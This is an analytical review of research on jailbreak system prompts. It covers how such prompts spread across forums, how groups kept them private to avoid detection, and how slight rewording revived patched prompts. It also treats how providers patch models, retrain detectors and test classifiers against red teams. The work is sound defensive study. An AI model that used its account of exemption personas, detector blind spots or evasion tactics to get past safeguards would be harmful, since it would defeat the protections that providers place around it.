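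Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) made the most controlled comparison, in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They gave 13 models the same requests and changed only the system prompt, using eight kinds of ordinary instruction, such as answering directly, refusing anything harmful or asking for clarification. They wanted to know whether a system prompt makes a model better at distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones, or only changes how readily it refuses.

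Signal detection theory separates a model's ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones from its reluctance to refuse. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, *F* the share of safe requests that it refuses, and *z* the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The ability is measured by *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and the reluctance by *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. Of the variation left unexplained by other factors, the kind of system prompt accounted for about 29% in *c* but only 8% in *d′*. Average *c* was 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering, and it was higher under the latter for all 13 models.

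For a model with a *d′* of 2.4, close to the averages in the study, those values mean that switching from the first kind of prompt to the second would cut refusals of unsafe requests from about 82% to 74%, and of safe requests from about 7% to 4%. None of the prompts was a jailbreak, yet an instruction to be helpful was enough to make refusals less frequent. Jailbreak system prompts plausibly push further in the same direction, although the study did not test that. Its results for the three leading commercial models are also tentative, because it tried only 28 to 30 requests on each, compared with 850 on each of the ten open-weight models.

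### The overlap with role-play

Shen and colleagues also compared prompts by meaning. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists, and plotted the results. Most jailbreak prompts landed near ordinary prompts about games, players and stories. The researchers read these nearby prompts and found that many asked ChatGPT to play a character, as jailbreaks often do. A detector that relies on meaning alone would therefore have trouble separating jailbreaks from ordinary prompts for writing games and fiction.

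A prompt's effect does not show whether it is a jailbreak either. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested role prompts from a popular community collection in which Shen and colleagues had found only two jailbreaks among 166 prompts. A "Philosophy Tutor" role made a model more susceptible to jailbreaks by 50 percentage points, while a "Performance Engineer" role made it less susceptible by 10. Neither the role nor the wording readily explained the differences. The philosophy tutor prompt is not a jailbreak, since nobody wrote it to obtain forbidden content, but a developer who uses it may unknowingly weaken the model's refusals.

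### Two prompts under review

A reviewer learns more by asking what the instructions are for than by asking whether they sound like role-play. For example, a company that hosts a writing tool might have to judge two system prompts. One is a novelist's character sheet for a smuggler in a 1970s port who swears, despises the police and never breaks character. The other contains a claim that the model is exempt from all rules, and a slot for any request.

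| Question | Character sheet | Exemption prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Does it tell the model to disregard the provider's rules? | No; the smuggler breaks the law within the story | Yes |
| Does it claim a permission that the provider has not given? | No | Yes, a general exemption |
| Would it serve equally well for an unrelated request? | No; it is about one character and one setting | Yes, the slot is there for that purpose |
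| Do the details serve a stated task? | Yes, they shape his voice and history | No task is stated |
| Does it contain a forbidden request? | No | No |

The last row is the same for both prompts, so a reviewer who searched only for harmful requests would approve the exemption prompt. Under Piet and colleagues' labels, the exemption prompt is a general-purpose jailbreak without a payload, and the character sheet is a harmless or borderline prompt.

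The question about unrelated requests is the most useful, and Piet and colleagues use an automated version of it. Their software removes the suspected payload from a prompt, inserts others on different subjects and checks how the model responds. If the model answers each new harmful request, the prompt is a general-purpose jailbreak. If it refuses them, the prompt is too weak to count as one. If it ignores them and keeps producing the original content, the prompt was probably written for a single purpose. A human reviewer can make much the same check by reading. If a request for a tax letter replaces the smuggler's next scene, most of the character sheet becomes irrelevant, but the exemption prompt needs no changes.

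A small edit can change whether a system prompt counts as a jailbreak. If the novelist added a line saying that the smuggler gives accurate answers to any question on any subject and never declines, the sheet would become a reusable exploit framed as fiction. If the novelist left the sheet unchanged but asked for a scene with working instructions for a weapon, only the request would be a problem. The exemption prompt remains a jailbreak system prompt even if every current model refuses to follow it, because the definition depends on the prompt writer's intent.

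## Tracking how jailbreak prompts are shared

A jailbreak system prompt found in a customer's console may already have circulated for months. Knowing where such prompts first appear and how fast they spread can help a provider decide which places to watch. The most detailed record of this spread covers 2023, when Shen and colleagues traced the prompts in their collection across Reddit, Discord and prompt-collection websites.

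### The route in 2023

In 2023, jailbreak prompts generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-collection websites an average of 23 days later. Reddit is a public site divided into forums called subreddits. Discord is a messaging service divided into servers, which people join through an invitation link. Prompt-collection websites are libraries of prompts that visitors can copy.

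The simplest design, a persona that need not follow the rules, spread in the usual way. The researchers first saw it on 8 January 2023, in a subreddit for sharing useful prompts of all kinds. Variants began to appear elsewhere on Reddit and on Discord on 9 February. Someone who watched only the websites would have learned of a typical design about three weeks late, and of some designs much later. A family of prompts that the researchers named "Anarchy" took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to get to Reddit.

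These dates show when prompts first appeared in the sample, which covered three subreddits, six Discord servers and three websites. An earlier post anywhere else would change the lag.

Sharing also shifted from Reddit and Discord to websites during the year. Until August, Reddit and Discord together accounted for between 62% and 100% of each month's jailbreak prompts. From September, websites accounted for about three quarters or more. Two of the larger families, one of them built on a claimed exemption, appeared only on a single website. Shen and colleagues explain that users had begun to offer a prompt and a model together as a service, and that Reddit and Discord were used more for promotion. Someone using such a service would not have needed to copy or even see the prompt.

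The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. One site supplied 405 of the 509 jailbreak prompts from websites, so the change may mostly reflect that site's growth. The researchers also stopped collecting from Reddit at the end of November but kept collecting from the other platforms into December, which would raise the websites' share in the final month.

### Why some groups kept prompts private

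Users seem to have deliberately slowed the spread of the "Anarchy" prompts. In Discord comments, the researchers found people explicitly asking others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. Providers can search public forums and train their models or filters on what they find, so a group that wants to keep using a prompt has a reason to limit the number of copies.

The researchers found the servers through a public directory, so the groups were not especially secret. They inspected the 20 largest results for "ChatGPT" and kept the six that had channels for collecting prompts, which excluded smaller or unlisted groups. The 23-day average also leaves out any prompt that never reached a website, since it has no lag to measure. The average therefore describes how quickly prompts spread if they spread at all, and is little evidence of how long a careful group can keep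 a prompt private.

### Who shared the prompts

Of the 7,308 accounts that uploaded prompts of any kind, 803 shared at least one jailbreak prompt, and 632 of those (about 79%) did so only once. Shen and colleagues conclude that most sharers were amateurs, which is plausible, though posting once doesn't show how skilled someone is. One person can also open several accounts, so the number of accounts may exceed the number of people.

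The researchers found a much more persistent group of 28 accounts that had refined and shared jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days. They averaged nine prompts each, for a total of about 250, or 18% of the collection. The most prolific account posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days. It joined discussions of strategy and quickly adapted prompts written for GPT-3.5 to newer models, including GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

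Sharing was more concentrated among individual accounts on Discord than on Reddit. Discord accounts that shared jailbreak prompts posted an average of about 2.6 each, compared with about 1.2 on Reddit, a figure calculated from the study's counts. On one Discord server, three accounts posted all 61 jailbreak prompts the researchers collected there.

A provider could learn a lot by following the persistent accounts, but it would miss most of the prompts. If the 632 one-time sharers each posted one prompt, they supplied about 45% of the collection.

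Most people who read jailbreak forums probably post nothing. The researchers collected prompts from 183 accounts in the subreddit r/ChatGPTJailbreak when it had about 13,500 members. Even if the collection missed many posts, only a small minority of the audience wrote prompts.

### What votes can show

JailbreakChat was a website devoted to jailbreak prompts, where visitors could vote on how well each one worked on ChatGPT. The vote totals gave newcomers a rough ranking of which to try first. The researchers collected 79 prompts from the site, dated February to May 2023, after which it stopped updating.

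A vote shows that somebody was satisfied, but not what they asked or what they counted as success. A voter might have tried one question once and been pleased that the model adopted the persona. Shen and colleagues' tests were far more demanding. They took five prompts from each of the 11 largest families and combined each prompt with 390 forbidden questions, asking every question five times, for a total of 1,950 attempts per prompt on each model. They counted an attempt as successful only if the reply answered the question. When a question asked for the steps to build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), a reply that only explained what a botnet is counted as a failure.

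Voters also had no results from plain requests to compare against. In some areas that OpenAI's rules then restricted, such as legal opinions and financial advice, the models answered more than 40% of the questions on average without a jailbreak. For political lobbying, plain questions sometimes succeeded more often than questions with a jailbreak attached, because some of the prompts were badly designed and caused refusals. A voter who asked about lobbying could therefore have credited a prompt with an answer that the prompt had made less likely.

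Votes go out of date too. OpenAI updated ChatGPT in June, September and November 2023, so every vote cast by May applied to an older version. Prompts posted earlier have also had more time to collect votes, whatever their quality.

How widely a prompt has spread is slightly better evidence that it works. Families with at least nine prompts reached seven sources and 24 accounts on average and lasted 208 days, while smaller families reached two sources and two accounts and lasted 42 days. The researchers suggest that people pass on the prompts that work. That may be right, but a larger family will tend to involve more accounts and sources anyway. Popularity is a reasonable guide to which prompts a provider should test first, since many people have probably tried the popular ones.

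### What a 2025 survey adds

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for collecting attacks on language models from online communities. Between January and May 2025, the system monitored Reddit, Discord, GitHub (a code-sharing site), X and specialist security forums. It searched posts for relevant terms, then used a language model to judge which ones described a real attack. This produced 352 candidates. The team could read 312 of the candidate files, and 198 remained after they removed near-duplicates.

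They then rewrote each item in 71 ways, for example by translating it, encoding it or adding an emotional appeal, and sent the rewrites to nine commercial models, four from OpenAI and five from Anthropic. The average success rate was 2.0%. By source, it was 2.8% for items found on Discord, 2.1% for Reddit, 1.7% for the security forums and 1.3% for GitHub. The breakdown includes no items from X.

Gasmi and colleagues read these figures as a sign that Discord produces the most effective attacks, because people there can refine a prompt together in real time. Their results by model family make that doubtful:

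| Source of the items | Items | Success on Claude models | Success on OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Reddit | 62 | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| GitHub | 36 | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Security forums | 15 | 1.9% | 1.5% |

Discord ranks first on the Claude models and GitHub ranks first on the OpenAI models, though GitHub's lead is too small to mean much. The overall ranking therefore depends on which models are tested. It also depends on the kinds of attack from each platform, since about half the Discord items relied on psychological pressure and two thirds of the GitHub items were technical. The platforms may affect the ranking only by attracting people who prefer one kind of attack.

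The paper's totals also call for some caution. It reports an overall success rate of 1.3% on OpenAI models but a rate of at least 1.5% for each of the four sources, which is impossible if the figures come from the same tests. The team also reports 199,368 model calls and attributes the excess over the planned number to retries. But 199,368 is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, which suggests that they ran all 312 readable files, including duplicates.

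Elsewhere, the paper reports success rates of 11% for low-risk items and 17% for moderate-risk ones, far above the 2.0% average. Those two rates are based on 22,152 tests (312 × 71), so they may count a rewrite as successful if it worked on any of the nine models, although the paper doesn't say so. The general finding that most attempts failed is probably reliable, but differences of half a percentage point between platforms are not.

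### Why the two sets of figures do not compare

Shen and colleagues' 2023 study, which found a 68.5% average on GPT-3.5, measured something different from the 2025 study that found 2.0%, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show that jailbreaks have almost stopped working. The newer models may well be harder to jailbreak.

| | Shen and colleagues | Gasmi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Reddit, Discord, prompt-collection websites and two datasets | Reddit, Discord, GitHub, X and security forums |
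| What they tested | 55 prompts from the 11 largest families | 198 distinct items, by the paper's count |
| How they tested it | Each prompt with 390 forbidden questions, five times each | 71 rewrites of each item |
| Models | Six, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Nine, from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| What counted as success | A reply that answered the question | Harmful content; partial or ambiguous replies counted separately |

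The 2023 tests used prompts from families that had already spread widely, and included some questions the models would often answer anyway. The 2025 average includes rewrites that may have ruined the item they started from. If an item worked in only one of its 71 versions, its success rate would be 1.4%, although a user who found that version could keep using it.

The definition of success matters even more. In the 2025 tests, about 45% of replies were neither clear refusals nor clear successes, a group that included partial compliance. A looser definition would have counted some of these as successes and could have raised the 2.0% success rate many times over.

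The 2025 survey can't show whether prompts still move between platforms as they did in 2023. It took a single snapshot, so it can't measure how long that movement takes, and the paper's diagrams of it are illustrative and don't record observed cases. The survey also didn't monitor prompt-collection websites, which had become the main source by late 2023, so the total used to calculate Discord's 43% share of the items excludes those sites.

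Private sharing is a gap in both studies. Gasmi and colleagues covered only public forums in English. They gave each item a risk score from 0 to 100, and since none scored above 47, they suggest that truly severe attacks are rare in public. But the score had three parts, each with a weight of 0.33, and one was how much attention an item had attracted online. A prompt that a group had kept out of online discussion could therefore score at most 66, however harmful or sophisticated it was, and the top band, "high risk", began at 67.

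The scores give a rough check on whether popular prompts are more likely to work. Their correlation with success was 0.318, so they accounted for about 10% of the variation in success. Each score combines attention with harm and sophistication, so the correlation doesn't show how much attention alone contributed.

### The ban of r/ChatGPTJailbreak

By 2023, r/ChatGPTJailbreak had gained 12,800 members in six months, which put it among the largest 5% of subreddits. It had more than 229,000 members when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to an 18 December report by the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025). One user complained that Reddit had given the community no warning.

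Reddit cited a breach of its Rule 8 on the banned page. PiunikaWeb says this rule usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit. Some people speculated that Reddit was protecting its agreements to supply data to AI companies such as OpenAI, but PiunikaWeb offers no evidence for this.

A few days later, WIRED reported that people were using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis, often without the women's consent (summarised in Mwende, 2025, *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*). In one Reddit thread, a user posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked others to replace her clothes with a bikini, and another user replied with a fake image. Reddit removed both posts after WIRED alerted it. A Reddit spokesperson said that the site's rules prohibit nonconsensual intimate media and that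 Reddit had banned the subreddit.

Mwende doesn't name that subreddit. Shopifreaks' *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis* (2025), a brief item in an e-commerce newsletter, identifies r/ChatGPTJailbreak as one place where users traded such tips before the ban.

Reddit cited Rule 8 on the page itself and a rule against intimate images in its comments on the thread. The forum could have broken both rules, but it is unclear whether the images prompted the ban. WIRED may have contacted Reddit before 18 December, as reporters often do before publishing, but neither account gives the date of the alert or links it to the decision.

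Some of what people shared there may not have needed a jailbreak. In WIRED's limited tests, basic requests in plain English produced the bikini images. Banning a forum can make such requests less visible, but anyone can write one without help, so only a change to the model or its filters would stop them from working.

### Whether a ban reduces sharing or moves it

PiunikaWeb also reported that displaced users were filling Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, but it cited no source and gave no numbers. Even if the report is accurate, sharing could still have fallen sharply overall.

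In 2023, r/ChatGPTJailbreak supplied 225 of the 1,405 jailbreak prompts in the collection, or 16%. The larger families had copies on seven sources on average, so losing one subreddit would have left most of them available elsewhere. Accounts that kept sharing prompts for months would probably have moved, since many already posted in several places. People who had shared a prompt once, or only read other people's, had less reason to follow.

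A ban might therefore reduce the number of casual users while barely affecting the most persistent prompt writers. It could also make prompts harder to track. If the writers moved from a public subreddit to Discord servers where members ask one another not to repost, a provider might take months to discover a design that it would previously have found by searching.

To measure a ban's effect, a researcher would need to count new prompts and active accounts on several platforms before and after it, and match copies of the same prompt across them. Comparing the banned forum with a similar one that stayed open would help separate the ban's effect from ordinary changes, such as a new model that makes old prompts useless. Activity on private servers would be the hardest to count, and much of the displaced activity might end up there.

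### Why people use the prompts

The prompts are only indirect evidence of what their users want, but fiction and sexual content clearly account for a good part of the demand. The most distinctive words in one of the larger prompt families of 2023 included "rpg" and "player", and those in another included "explicit". Piet and colleagues excluded single-purpose role-play, most of it sexual, which made up about 39% of their de-duplicated entries.

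Some people are testing security. The GitHub sources that Gasmi and colleagues monitored included repositories of security research and attack demonstrations, and PiunikaWeb notes the long-standing argument that jailbreaking helps researchers understand a model's limits. Many accounts shared one prompt and never returned. The people behind them may have been curious or disappointed, or may have used a new account for each post. The fake bikini images are abuse of the women in the photographs, whatever the people who made them intended.

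These sources can't reliably show what proportion of users have each motive. People who post prompts may want different things from the much larger number who copy them, and forum members include journalists, researchers and providers' own staff. Motives are even harder to infer from a general-purpose exploit, because the same exemption prompt could be used to write a fight scene for a novel or to try to create a nude image of a stranger. The request that would distinguish these uses is usually in the provider's logs, not on the forum.

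## Patching models and detectors against shared prompts

A provider that finds a jailbreak prompt on a forum can retrain the model to refuse requests that come with the prompt, or update a separate detector to block them. Either patch may stop exact copies of the prompt. How long the patch lasts depends on how quickly people rewrite the prompt and how quickly the provider can respond.

### Retraining the model or updating a detector

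Retraining a leading model is slow and expensive. Piet and colleagues note that a deployed model's safety training is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. The provider also has to check that the new training hasn't made the model worse at other tasks or too quick to refuse. Even then, an application gets the patch only when it switches to the new version.

A detector performs only one task, so it can be much smaller than the model it protects. Piet and colleagues built theirs from a Llama model with about three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and trained it on a single graphics processor. A provider can replace a detector without changing the model, and can often use the same detector with several models.

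Anthropic patched a detector in the summer of 2026, soon after it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Amazon researchers had reported a way to prompt the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide code for attacking one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Their report led to a US export control order, and Anthropic withdrew the model for all users. Anthropic objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify recalling a commercial model.

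Fable 5 was available again by early July, with an improved classifier trained to block the reported behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, so it is a weak guide to how the classifier handles variants. But the launch, report, withdrawal and patch all took place within about a month, which would be very fast for retraining a leading model.

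### The November 2023 patch

In 2023, Shen and colleagues ran the most detailed public test of a patch against shared prompts. They tried their 55 jailbreak prompts on six models, making 107,250 attempts on each. The average attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests that a model answered, was 0.685 on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It ranged from 0.555 on Google's PaLM 2 to 0.870 on Dolly, an open model that answered most of the questions without a jailbreak.

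The researchers then repeated the GPT-3.5 test on two later versions:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average of the 55 prompts | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 |
| 13 June 2023 | 0.413 | 0.671 | 0.997 |
| 6 November 2023 | 0.416 | 0.103 | 0.477 |

The June update barely affected the prompts. After the November update, 39 of the 55 (about 71%) had a success rate below 0.1.

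On the November version, a forbidden question was about four times as likely to get an answer without a jailbreak as with one. When the researchers attached the prompts that no longer worked to harmless questions, such as "What is 1 + 1?", the model still refused to answer. OpenAI had apparently made the service recognise the prompts themselves. The researchers suspected an undisclosed safeguard, but they could not tell from outside whether OpenAI had retrained the model or added a detector.

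The patch also worked on less popular prompts, though not quite as well. Average success for a sample of 129 prompts from smaller families fell from 0.644 in March to 0.162 in November, but three still succeeded more than 80% of the time. Slightly rewording the patched prompts restored much of their success.

### Three external filters

Developers can also add their own filter. Shen and colleagues tested three with GPT-3.5, and none reduced the 0.685 average by much. OpenAI's moderation service lowered it by 0.091, a moderation model from the OpenChatKit project by 0.030, and Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails by 0.019. The researchers suspect that the filters' training data limited what they could detect.

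OpenAI's service did much better against the most effective prompts, cutting their success rate from 0.994 to 0.563, but this may have been partly accidental. Health advice isn't one of the harms the service covers, and it flagged none of the model's answers to plain health questions. Yet it reduced the best jailbreak's success rate on the same questions by 0.833. It may have been flagging the abusive language that some of the prompts tell the model to use.

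### How a detector ages

A detector trained on one set of jailbreak prompts may miss those written a few months later. To measure this, Piet and colleagues built *JailbreaksOverTime*, a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign requests dated February to December 2023. The benign requests came from real conversations with a public chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from the collection by Shen and colleagues, after relabelling.

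Most of the other jailbreaks, about 3,000, were simulated. The researchers used archived copies of JailbreakChat, the voting site, to track the popularity of 76 exploits. They then drew ten a day, imitating a novice or an experienced user with equal probability. The novice chose exploits in proportion to their net votes, and the experienced user in proportion to how fast those votes were rising. If one exploit had 300 votes and was gaining none, while another had 100 and was gaining ten a day, the novice would pick the first three times out of four, and the experienced user would always pick the second. They gave each exploit drawn a different payload.

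In one study, a detector was trained on the first month of data and then left unchanged. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. A provider that tested such a detector only at launch wouldn't know that it had got worse.

The real decline could be faster or slower. The 3,000 samples came from only 76 exploits, so the detector processed many of them repeatedly, and real traffic is probably more varied.

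### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Retraining every week would keep the detector up to date, but paying people to label every request would cost far too much. Piet and colleagues therefore had the detector label its own training data:

1. People label the first month of requests, and the researchers train a detector on them.
2. The detector labels each request that arrives during the following week.
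3. The researchers add those requests to the training data, treating the detector's labels as correct.
4. They retrain the detector on all the data so far and use the new version for the next week.

This worked as well as having people label everything. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole test period at two false positive rates.

| Detector | Missed at a 0.1% false positive rate | Missed at a 1% false positive rate |
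|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.3% | 0.2% |

For comparison, Meta's ready-made PromptGuard detector missed 13.1% at the 1% rate.

Training the detector on its own guesses worked here because the prompts changed slowly. A new version of a known exploit usually looked enough like the old one for the detector to label it correctly, and training on that version then helped it recognise the next. The method would fail if the prompts changed suddenly, because the detector would label the new jailbreaks as benign and then train on those wrong labels.

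The method also needs enough human-labelled data at the start. When people had labelled only the first week, the self-trained detector could not reach a 0.1% false positive rate. At 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for a detector retrained on human labels. With monthly instead of weekly retraining, it missed 4.4%, hardly better than the 4.5% missed without any retraining.

Retraining the detector on only the half of the data it classified with the least confidence, to save money, didn't work either. At a 1% false positive rate, the retrained detector missed 2.2% of jailbreaks, slightly more than it missed without any retraining.

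### A monitor that tests the exploit

Piet and colleagues built a second tool, the active monitor, to catch jailbreaks that look nothing like earlier ones. It checks whether a suspected exploit makes a model answer known harmful questions, and it runs only when OpenAI's moderation service has rated a model's reply as harmful. A language model first separates the exploit from its payload, correctly about 95% of the time. The monitor then attaches the exploit to ten harmful requests, sends them to a small model that normally refuses all ten, and has the moderation service rate the replies.

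Each of the ten requests is for a different type of harm, and the monitor flags a prompt if the replies contain at least five types. Ten violent replies from a prompt written for a violent story would count as only one type.

At a 1% false positive rate, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply and 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts. The retrained detector did better, although many of the attempts the monitor missed had failed anyway. Some of the monitor's false alarms were harmless requests containing words such as "wound" or "abuse".

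The monitor did much better on new kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues tested two automated methods of producing jailbreaks that were not in the dataset. Among the attacks that produced harmful replies, the monitor caught 51% for one method and 79% for the other, while the retrained detector caught 10% and 14%. They suggest that analysts could use the monitor to find new types of jailbreak and then add examples to the detector's training data.

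### What the rates mean for a million requests

Even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, false alarms can easily outnumber real ones because most requests are legitimate. If a service receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks, the detector that retrains weekly on its own labels would wrongly flag 999 legitimate requests at that rate.

| | At a 0.1% false positive rate | At a 1% false positive rate |
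|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks caught | 997 | 998 |
| Jailbreaks missed | 3 | 2 |
| Legitimate requests flagged | 999 | 9,990 |
| Share of alarms that are right | About 50% | About 9% |

At the lower rate, the detector raises 1,996 alarms, about half of them for actual jailbreaks. At the higher rate, it catches one more jailbreak but flags 8,991 more legitimate requests.

The share of correct alarms also depends on how common jailbreaks are. If *p* is the share of requests that are jailbreaks, *m* the share of jailbreaks missed and *f* the false positive rate, then

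share of alarms that are right = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*].

If only 100 of the million requests were jailbreaks, the same detector at the 0.1% rate would flag about 1,000 legitimate requests and catch about 100 jailbreaks, so roughly 9% of its alarms would be right. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, about one request in six is a jailbreak, which is probably far more than on an ordinary service. A provider that tested its detector on such a dataset would probably overestimate the share of alarms that would be right in actual use.

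### What the dataset leaves out

Piet and colleagues' results cover human-written, general-purpose jailbreaks from 2023. Each jailbreak is a single message, so the results don't cover attacks that develop over a conversation, or attacks that put the exploit in a system prompt and send the payload later.

The researchers also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it, which is probably the most important limitation. The prompts in the dataset changed as people tried to keep up with ChatGPT, not with this detector. If a provider used it, persistent prompt writers would learn from which prompts it blocked, and their prompts might change too fast for a detector that relies on its own labels.

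### Anthropic's classifiers against paid attackers

Anthropic tests its classifiers against people who are trying to get past them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four designs. The oldest has separate classifiers for the request and the reply, and testers found ways to make each look harmless on its own. The second design replaces them with one classifier that reads the reply together with the request. The third adds a first check that takes less computation. In the fourth, that check is a probe of the model's internal state, which adds almost no computation because the model has already produced that state.

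Testers had to find a jailbreak that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper counts a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
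|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 28 |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last design, and none found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. Its cost is much lower than the first design's, but the ranking by robustness is less certain because the last design's figure rests on a single vulnerability. At the first design's rate, the 198,000 attempts on the last design would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. There is better evidence that the three newer designs as a group are an improvement, since they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the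 first design's rate. The comparison is still imperfect because Anthropic changed some of the questions and the rewards between tests, and the classifiers protected different models.

Skilled attackers outside the bounty programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks (ones that work on most forbidden requests in a given field) for the two-stage design without the probe. The paper also warns that bugs in the surrounding software can act as jailbreaks, so a provider has to test the whole service as well as the classifier.

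Getting an answer past a classifier may also make the answer worse. Of two attacks on the older design, one reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and the other reduced it to 49%. Because the loss varied so much, Anthropic expects attackers to find methods that lower accuracy less. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent research suggesting that the loss disappears as models become more capable.

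Separate classifiers also make public claims of successful jailbreaks harder to assess. In June 2026, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that overcoming the model's refusals does not disable its classifiers, that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

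### Results across providers in 2026

Timm and colleagues, working with the research organisation FAR.AI, made a broader comparison in July 2026. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online communities, and adapted them instead of copying the original prompts. They expected exact copies to work less well because providers patch prompts that circulate widely.

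The researchers combined the techniques into 1,000 random jailbreaks, and an experienced tester designed another 500. They tried each jailbreak on a few requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, then tried the ones that did well on all 72 requests in each field. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one field.

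| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 designed by the tester | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. When the researchers checked their automated scoring against human judgements, it had missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. The cost estimates assume that the attacker has the researchers' software.

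A model that scores zero may still be vulnerable to these techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random combinations is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with about 0.3% of all combinations working, or some 300,000 jailbreaks.

Improvements in one field don't necessarily carry over to others. Ten of the tester's jailbreaks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

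It is unclear how much a reviewer can learn from the study about jailbreak system prompts. Its techniques include setting up a persona in the system prompt, but according to its description of the method, each jailbreak was sent to the model as a single user message. Some of the models have also since been replaced. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

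Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which revise a prompt based on the model's responses. Published results for slightly older models suggest adaptive attacks are much harder to stop. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100 on resistance to jailbreaks. Grok 4.1 scored 99 on fixed jailbreaks and 38 on an adaptive attack, and Gemini 3 scored 95 and 20. GPT-5 scored 99 and 75, while Claude 4.5 scored above 95 on both. A provider that tested only against a list of known prompts could badly overestimate its protection.

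### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute measure how long it takes them to break a model's safeguards. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, but every system the institute tested was still vulnerable.

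The gains are uneven even within one model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team (the staff who simulate attacks), describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological misuse requests but about ten minutes for other harmful categories. The speaker attributed the improvements to effort and investment, such as separate classifiers, rather than to more capable models. A jailbreak system prompt for fraud or harassment may therefore still work on a model that is very hard to misuse for biology.

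More recent results suggest that several hours is still enough for a skilled team. The red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026). In February, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

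The AI Security Institute tells companies about the problems it finds. It reported that its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

### How bug bounties bring in new jailbreaks

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws instead of using or publishing them, so a provider can learn about a jailbreak before it reaches a forum. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic says it pays substantial rewards for universal jailbreaks. It also pays outside companies to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and has prepared several options for responding quickly.

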